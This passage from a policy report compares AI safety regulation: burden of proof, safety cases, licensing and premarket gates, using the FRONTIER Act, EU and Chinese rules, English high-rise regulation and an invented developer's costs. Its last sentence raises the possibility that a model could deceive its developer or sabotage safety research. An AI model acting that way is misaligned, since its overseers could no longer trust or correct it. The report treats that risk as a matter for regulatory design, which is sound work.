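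Larkfield would then have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. If Larkfield applied on the tenth day, the decision could come as late as day 40. The provisional order would lapse on day 45 unless the Secretary had replaced it with a final order, which lasts 90 days. The model could therefore stay off the market for 135 days without a renewal. Each renewal can last up to 90 days and requires a new finding based on the facts at the time. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to 10 years in prison.

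At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. Affirmative safety would instead put the burden on the developer, but the Secretary's burden is relatively light. The bill does not define "adequate evidence". In federal contracting rules, the term means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is well short of "more likely than not". The Secretary also needs to show only a risk, not that an attack is coming. "Imminent catastrophic risk" means a present or impending risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

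This standard of proof is low enough that the Secretary might be able to suspend Larkfield's model based on its second trial, but not if the Secretary read "material" and "imminent" strictly.

The same department also issues the order, holds the hearing and decides whether it has met its own burden of proof. Courts may not review a provisional order until there is a final one, except on constitutional grounds. A court can overturn the final order only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or unlawful. Larkfield would have to persuade the judge of that, so the burden would shift to the company in court.

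Even so, Anthropic would have been better off under this process in June. The department would have had to describe the source of the danger and state what would end the order, and it would have faced a 45-day limit. The bill would also make the emergency process the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk (Rep. Trahan's office, *Section-by-Section Summary*). But because this restriction depends on the reason for acting, an administration could avoid it by sending another export-control letter that cites the danger of foreign military intelligence instead.

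Anthropic's best factual argument might also have been weaker under the bill, which excludes information that people can already get from a source "other than a foundation model". Showing that rival AI models could find the same vulnerabilities would not meet that exclusion. Anthropic could still have argued that the help was publicly available in the ordinary sense, so Fable 5 had added no risk.

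The Under Secretary could raise the computing and spending thresholds but not lower them, so the bill would not cover a small model with dangerous abilities unless Congress amended it. The bill had not become law by early December 2026, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends on January 3, 2027.

### Other laws and proposals

*Anthropic's draft bill.* On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), evaluators would need no license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft therefore contains none of the four requirements. Its main difference from the FRONTIER Act is that the House bill would let Commerce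 suspend Larkfield's model first and justify the decision later, while Anthropic's draft would keep the model available until a judge was convinced. That protects companies from a repeat of June, but it could be too slow for a model already helping attackers. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

*State laws.* California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and tell the state about critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to follow California's approach, takes effect in January 2027. It also requires large developers to file a statement with a state office, similar to registration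 under the FRONTIER Act. Trahan's office lists both laws and Illinois's SB 315 as the closely related statutes that the federal bill's preemption clause is meant to cover. Under laws of this type, Larkfield could release its model on Monday as long as it published its assessment and described it honestly. An attorney general could sue over a broken promise or a false statement, but would have to prove the violation.

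The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of models that pose systemic risk can sign its safety and security chapter, which commits them to giving the EU's AI Office a model report for each such model, normally by the time it goes on the market. The report must justify the developer's view that the risks are acceptable, describe the safety margins and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. This is the closest any current AI law comes to requiring a safety case, though the code does not prescribe a full chain of claims and evidence.

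Under the code of practice for the EU AI Act, the developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and does not wait for approval. A company that does not sign the code has to demonstrate to the European Commission that it complies with the Act by other adequate means, so developers bear part of the burden of persuasion. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, and can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

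*China's registration of generative AI services.* Under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, a provider whose public service could influence opinion or mobilize people must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. In practice, providers wait for officials to accept the filing before they launch. Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the general public on August 31, 2023, after it received approval. Under the accompanying technical standard, reviewers put at least 1,000 randomly chosen test questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

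China thus requires premarket approval and makes the provider show that its service passes. The tests mostly concern content, including politically forbidden content, so passing them would be little evidence about Larkfield's biology trials. The measures do not apply to a model that a company uses only internally. The approval covers a service and does not license the company as an AI developer.

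*Third Way's proposal.* Sexton's memo for Third Way is still only a proposal from a think tank. It calls for a gate, with mandatory vetting of frontier models before public release. How strict the gate would be depends on the other questions, and the memo's comparisons with medicines, nuclear technology and cars suggest different answers. If reviewers could only give advice, Larkfield would wait for it and then release its model anyway.

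*The Altman–Brockman proposal.* On November 30, 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, November 2026). To pass a limit, a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. This is affirmative safety with a gate at a level of capability, so it could stop a lab before it had any product to release. Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023. An agreement among labs needs no agency, but someone must still judge whether the safeguards are adequate. If each lab judged its own, the burden of proof would have little force, because a lab that wanted to go ahead would only have to persuade itself.

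The suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, with Anthropic's own figures and an offer to collaborate. Kaplan also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push labs toward reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results. These objections concern where the limit would be set, and a better metric would answer them without changing who has to show what.

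### The measures compared

"License" in the table means continuing permission to carry on an activity, so registration does not count. The exception is the June directive, where "license" means the export license Anthropic needed.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Must the developer prove safety? | Safety case? | License? | Approval before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | In force; framework unpublished | No | No | No | No |
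| Export-control directive to Anthropic | Lifted June 30 | In effect, with no stated standard | No | Yes, for use by foreign nationals | No, the models were already out |
| Government request on GPT-5.6 | Ended in July | Unclear | No | No | In effect, with no legal duty |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | No; the Secretary must justify a suspension | No | For assessors only | No |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Under revision | No; the government must persuade a court | No | No | No |
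| California, New York and Illinois laws | California's in force; New York's from January 2027; Illinois's enacted | No | No | No | No |
| EU code of practice | In force for signatories | Partly, against the developer's own criteria | Close to one | No | No |
| China's registration rules | In force | Yes, mainly about content | No | No | Yes, for public services |
| Third Way's proposal | Proposal | Depends on the standard of review | Not implied by vetting | Not implied by vetting | Yes |
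| Altman–Brockman proposal | Proposal | Yes, at each capability limit | Form left open | No | A gate at each limit, with no official needed |

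## Cost and feasibility: which requirement causes which burden

Each of the four requirements creates a different burden. Under affirmative safety, the burden of proof and the standard attached to it determine how much testing a developer has to do. A safety case takes time from the skilled people who write it and from those who review it. Premarket approval costs the developer whatever it would have earned while waiting. Licensing brings application and compliance costs, and it gives the regulator power over the whole firm, which burdens the firm even in years when the regulator takes no action. An estimate of what "an FDA for AI" would cost therefore means little unless it is clear which of the four requirements are included.

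### One release, with invented prices

Suppose a country imposes all four requirements, and Larkfield, the invented company with the conflicting biology trials, wants to release a new model. It spends $40 million on testing, $3 million on the written argument and $5 million on its license. The regulator takes three months to decide, and each month of delay costs Larkfield $20 million in lost profit. The delay accounts for $60 million of the $108 million total.

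| Invented rules | Testing | Written argument | License | Waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four requirements | $40m | $3m | $5m | $60m | **$108m** |
| All except the gate | $40m | $3m | $5m | $0 | **$48m** |
| Burden of proof alone | $40m | $0 | $0 | $0 | **$40m** |
| 30-day notify-and-wait rule alone | $20m | $0 | $0 | $20m | **$40m** |

Larkfield does half as much testing in the last row because officials would have to find a reason to stop the release, so the company gains less from a large trial. The last two rows cost the same. The burden of proof alone produces twice as much evidence, but officials might not see it until the model is on sale. The notify-and-wait rule gives officials 30 days with the model and half as much evidence.

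These figures probably overstate what the rules cost, because Larkfield would have tested its model anyway. If it would have spent $25 million without any law, the burden of proof adds only $15 million. Buhl and colleagues similarly distinguish between the costs of a safety case that every developer has to pay, for keeping records and turning them into an argument, and the cost of improving risk management, which only developers with poor risk management have to pay. The cost of waiting also depends on what Larkfield would have done anyway. If it needs two months to prepare its launch and can do so during the review, a three-month review delays the launch by one month and costs $20 million.

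Tightening one requirement can also raise the cost of another. Suppose the regulator raises the standard of proof so that Larkfield has to measure its model's effect on novices twice as precisely. That takes about four times as many participants. If the trial was $10 million of the testing budget, it now costs $40 million, and testing as a whole costs $70 million. The longer file costs $4 million to write, and reviewers need four months to read it. The total rises from $108 million to $159 million. Of the extra $51 million, $20 million appears under waiting, although the higher standard of proof caused it. Anyone who looked only at the waiting column would wrongly conclude that the gate had been made more burdensome.

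### High-rise buildings in England

England recently introduced both an approval gate and a safety case duty under one regulator. After the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in London in 2017, Parliament passed the Building Safety Act 2022, which created a Building Safety Regulator for high-rise buildings.

The gate, called gateway 2, applies to construction. Since October 2023, with some exemptions, nobody may start building work on a high-rise until the regulator has approved the plans. The safety case duty applies to occupied blocks, whose owners must assess the risks of fire and structural failure, take all reasonable steps to control them and prepare a safety case report. When the regulator tells them to, they must also apply for a certificate that they are meeting their duties.

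The comparison is useful because the Act left the technical requirements largely unchanged, as the Building Safety Regulator explained in evidence to Parliament in 2025. Tall buildings have to meet much the same standards for structure and fire safety as other buildings. But since October 2023, the Act has required builders of tall buildings to get approval before starting work, while builders of other buildings can still start without waiting for it. The Act also increased how much applicants have to show to get approval.

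The regulator is supposed to decide within 12 weeks on a new building and within 8 weeks on work to an existing one, but it has taken much longer. The table gives median waits in weeks. The 2025 figures come from Housing Today (2026), those for April to June from the Building Safety Regulator (2026), and the latest, for the 12 weeks to November 1, from its *Building control approval application data* (2026).

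| Type of work | Target | August 2025 | April–June 2026 | August–October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New buildings and conversions | 12 | 43 | 22 | 20 |
| External repairs, such as replacing cladding | 8 | 43 | 35 | 32 |
| Internal refurbishment | 8 | Not given | 28 | 30 |

The regulator gave Parliament several reasons for the delays. It had planned to borrow building inspectors, fire officers and engineers from other organizations, and the teams took an average of five to six weeks to convene. It turned away 40% of applications at an initial check, often because they lacked basic information that the law required. Each request for more information could add several weeks. Applications also surged in early 2024, when the transitional arrangements ended, and the failure of two private inspection firms moved 50 partly or nearly finished buildings into the new system at once.

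The wait for new buildings then halved while the gate stayed in place, so most of the delay in 2025 was avoidable even with a gate. In August 2025 the regulator opened a unit with its own inspectors and engineers, and by June 2026 it had used 152 internal staff and 493 people from outside on these applications. The approval rate for new buildings also rose, from 39% to 95%. Applicants may have sent better files, or reviewers may have become easier to satisfy, and the published figures don't distinguish between these explanations. At 20 weeks, the wait is still well over the target.

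The safety case duty also ran into trouble, with different effects. By the end of August 2025 the regulator had decided 346 applications for certificates and refused 268. Fire Safety Matters' *BSR to introduce “more proportionate approach” for HRB assessments* (2026) reported in July that assessments were taking twice as long as expected and that the regulator had refused 66% so far that year. Applicants often described the procedures they had followed but said too little about how well they controlled the risks. The regulator decided to call for new applications only when necessary while it redesigned the process.

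Residents can normally stay in the building after a refusal. The owner gets a list of things to fix, and its legal duties continue whether or not the regulator has reviewed its file. So the approval gate caused the delays to construction, and slow reviewing made them worse. The safety case duty caused extra work for owners and, in some blocks, extra charges for residents.

The gate also delayed safety improvements. Repairs to existing outside walls, including the removal of flammable cladding, had the longest median wait. In December 2025 a House of Lords committee complained about this and recommended exempting smaller works from the approval process (The Construction Index, *Building Safety Regulator delays unacceptable says Lords committee*, 2025). Internal refurbishments made up 218 of the regulator's 403 decisions in the latest period. A gate for AI that covered every update would risk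 the same problems.

It is less clear how many homes gateway 2 delayed. On November 1, 2026, about 24,800 homes had passed it but work on site had not started, slightly more than the 24,700 under construction. Some builders were probably still getting ready, but others may have lacked money or buyers. The wait for approval could also grow again, because builders rushed to apply before a new levy took effect in October, leaving 183 applications for new buildings and conversions pending. At the latest pace of 42 decisions every 12 weeks, those would take about a year to clear, or less if many prove invalid.

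A 20-week wait matters more for an AI model, which a rival may overtake within months, than for a tower that will stand for decades. But an AI regulator would receive far fewer applications, since only a handful of companies train frontier models.

### Safety cases compared with fixed rules

A regulator could avoid judging arguments by writing fixed rules, such as a list of tests that every model must pass. According to Buhl and colleagues, developers usually find it cheaper to show that they followed a rule than to argue that a system is safe, and they know in advance what will satisfy the regulator. But badly written rules can cost more than safety arguments, because they make companies pay for tests and safeguards that achieve little.

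The choice between rules and safety cases mainly affects when the regulator spends money. Rules are expensive to write and update, but compliance is fairly easy to check. Safety cases may cost less to set up, because describing a good argument can be easier than specifying every precaution, but each one needs its own review by someone with good judgment.

Some invented figures show why the number of developers matters. Suppose a regulator that sets rules spends $12 million a year writing and updating them, plus $500,000 checking each model. Under safety cases, it spends $2 million a year on guidance and $2.5 million on each review. The two approaches cost the same at five models a year. At three models, safety cases cost $9.5 million and rules $13.5 million. At 20 models, safety cases cost $52 million and rules $22 million.

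Buhl and colleagues also think the extra cost is bearable while only a few well-funded companies are at the frontier, but they are less sure that this will last. If many more companies could train dangerous models, a regulator that had to read every argument closely would fall behind.

### Who would do the reviewing in the United States

The obvious reviewer of American models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (now listed on NIST's site as the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*), which tests models under voluntary agreements. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put the center's fiscal 2026 funding at about $15 million, from a $10 million appropriation and half of a two-year loan. It also estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in total, so the whole budget would pay for about 43 people, with nothing left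 for computing.

Sexton considers this too little to assess models reliably and proposes at least $100 million a year. Other proposals vary a great deal:

- The White House asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal 2027.
- A House bill to give the center a permanent legal basis would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, told a hearing in July that the real need was closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Obernolte had offered an amendment for that amount and withdrawn it.
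- The Institute for Progress estimated $26 million for a minimal center and $84 million for one that could do everything in the administration's AI plan.
- Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposed an enlarged center costing $67–155 million a year, after $155–275 million to set it up with secure computing facilities.

The institute's estimates cover running tests, writing standards and advising other agencies. A center that could refuse a release would also need lawyers, case managers, people to handle appeals, and stable leadership. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described a tiny office that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

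If the law required a positive decision before release, the shortage would leave models waiting for review. Under a notify-and-wait rule, the deadline would pass and developers would release models with little or no examination. If developers only had to be able to prove safety when asked, the center would rarely ask, and a company might reasonably bet that it would never have to provide proof.

Waiting times can also become much longer than the average review time suggests. Suppose 12 new models arrive each year, and each review occupies ten people for three months. A staff of 43 could keep up, since it could complete about 17 reviews a year. If a higher standard of proof increased each review to 15 people for four months, the same staff could complete only about nine. The backlog would grow by about three models a year, and the wait would get longer until someone hired more reviewers, lowered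 the standard or let some models through.

Hiring more reviewers would probably be worth the cost. In the invented example, one month of delay to one model costs Larkfield $20 million, which is more than the center's annual budget. If a larger staff shortened the wait by a month for each of 12 such models, the companies would gain $240 million. Congress could have the companies pay for the review through fees, like those the FDA charges. With 12 models a year, a $100 million budget would require a fee of about $8 million per model.

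### Four inferences that mix up the requirements

People often argue against one requirement by citing a cost or difficulty that a different requirement causes. Four such arguments recur in debates about AI. The closest published versions tend to be more careful than the short ones.

#### Drug approval takes years, so a burden of proof on AI developers would too

Sexton, who supports mandatory vetting, warns that developers release frontier models every few months, while agencies such as the FDA can take years to act, or even decades if Congress drafts the rules too strictly. This is a fair objection to requiring a government agency's approval before release. It is an objection to placing the burden of proof on companies only if they must also stay off the market until the question is settled. British employers, for example, have carried a burden of proof since 1974 without having to wait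 for approval.

Medicines take years to develop mostly because researchers have to run trials and wait to see what happens to patients. The FDA aims to decide most applications for new drugs within about a year. Most of the time therefore comes from the standard of proof, and a company that wanted to meet the same standard would still need that time even without a premarket approval requirement.

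Whether AI is similar to drugs depends on the harm. Larkfield could test in a few weeks whether its model helps novices plan a dangerous experiment, but not what five years of talking to a chatbot does to teenagers. If a law required developers to prove claims about such long-term effects before release, the comparison with drugs would be about right.

#### Nobody can yet write a convincing safety case for advanced AI, so licensing is impossible

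The premise has good support. Buhl and colleagues thought in 2024 that making such a case for highly dangerous systems might require major scientific advances, and METR's criticism of Anthropic's August risk report suggests that the difficulty remains. But Buhl and colleagues conclude that developers should not deploy such systems until they can make an adequate case, not that a regulator would be unable to license the developers.

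Licensing becomes impossible only if the license depends on a convincing safety case for the model. A legislature could instead license companies based on their security, finances and reporting, which inspectors already know how to check in other industries. Under England's high-rise rules, owners fail the safety assessment in most cases and still run their buildings, so permission to operate need not depend on a convincing safety case.

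A license of this kind could mislead people into assuming that a licensed company's models are safe. That risk is a reason to describe the license accurately, and perhaps to doubt that it achieves enough, but the regulator could still issue it.

#### Safety cases are only documents, so requiring them is cheap

The written argument is the smallest cost in the invented example, at $3 million out of $108 million. Buhl and colleagues say that templates and shared standards can reduce the cost of documentation. But they also say that a safety case presupposes fairly good risk management, which is the expensive part for a company that lacks it. Cheap documentation therefore makes the requirement cheap only if the company already has the evidence.

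This was not true of many owners of English high-rises. A few had not considered structural failure, and volunteers who ran their own blocks struggled to work out what the regulator wanted. The large AI companies are much better prepared than these volunteers, and several already publish long risk reports. Requiring only a safety case would probably add little to their costs.

A safety case costs more if the regulator can order Larkfield to withdraw its model because of a weak argument. Larkfield will then want the larger trial, outside experts and perhaps lawyers. Most of the new spending comes from having to convince the regulator as well as write the document. Supporters of safety cases sometimes want the safety benefits of this requirement at the low cost of a duty only to write the document.

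Reviewing costs money as well, because officials who read the documents carefully need the skilled staff that England's regulator was short of.

#### Licensing favors established companies, so any duty to prove safety does too

Londoño argues that letting an agency decide when a model is safe enough to release would probably lead to political interference and regulatory capture, in which the agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. This objection to licensing concerns officials' discretion before release. It mostly does not carry over to a burden of proof that a court applies later, because officials then have much less to trade for favors.

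The argument about money carries over better. Larkfield's testing costs $40 million and its license costs $5 million. If a rival with a tenth of Larkfield's revenue had to run the same tests, the duty to prove safety would burden that rival more heavily than Larkfield, even without licensing or premarket approval. So the conclusion can be true even though the inference is poor. The inference also needs the premises that the law covers small companies and that they have to spend about as much on evidence as large ones.

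Deadlines and provisional licenses would not reduce the cost of producing evidence, but lawmakers could reduce it by funding tests that any developer may use. The Institute for Progress proposes that an enlarged center devote much of its early technical effort to building such tests, and it expects some to last many years before they need major updates. That seems optimistic for a technology that changes this fast, but even a test that lasted two years would save a new developer from designing its own.

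It is unclear whether fixed rules protect against regulatory capture better than safety cases do. Buhl and colleagues note that companies might find it easier to lobby a regulator while it writes its rules than to influence its review of each safety case. But a regulator that relies on companies to propose the right precautions may never develop its own expertise.

### When nobody can meet the standard

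One feasibility objection remains strong despite these distinctions. If the tests are too weak for anyone to meet the standard, a burden of proof on developers combined with a gate stops every release. Larkfield would wait indefinitely, losing $240 million in profit for each year the tests stayed too weak, and spending more on lawyers or writers would not shorten the wait.

Without the gate, Larkfield could release its model, and the consequences would depend on the penalty. A maximum fine of $10 million would not deter a company earning $20 million a month from the model. An order to withdraw the model would work as a ban from the day the regulator issued it.

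Buhl and colleagues would hold back systems whose safety can't be justified in writing. They find it hard to imagine that, in practice, people could have good reasons to think a system safe but be unable to write them down. A critic should probably challenge this. An experienced engineer may trust a model after months of use without being able to say why, although the same feeling has misled engineers before.

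Stopping the release may still be right if the possible loss is large enough. But supporters should admit that the law would block the release for as long as the tests stayed weak, and should not describe this as a delay of a few months.

A regulator can sometimes approve part of a proposal instead of accepting or rejecting all of it. In 2025 England's building regulator planned to let builders get approval for early work, probably including foundations, before they applied for the rest of the building. It also let some projects begin while applicants settled non-critical details. Buhl and colleagues similarly suggest that developers may need to write safety cases for particular applications when they cannot justify a general release.

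Larkfield might be unable to prove that its model is safe to offer to anyone with a free account, but able to prove that it is safe to offer to 50 vetted hospitals that agree to keep records of how staff use it. If the hospitals brought in 40% of the expected profit, the gate would cost Larkfield $12 million a month instead of $20 million. Limiting access this way works when the danger comes from users. It does little to reduce the risk that the model itself might deceive its developer or sabotage its safety research.
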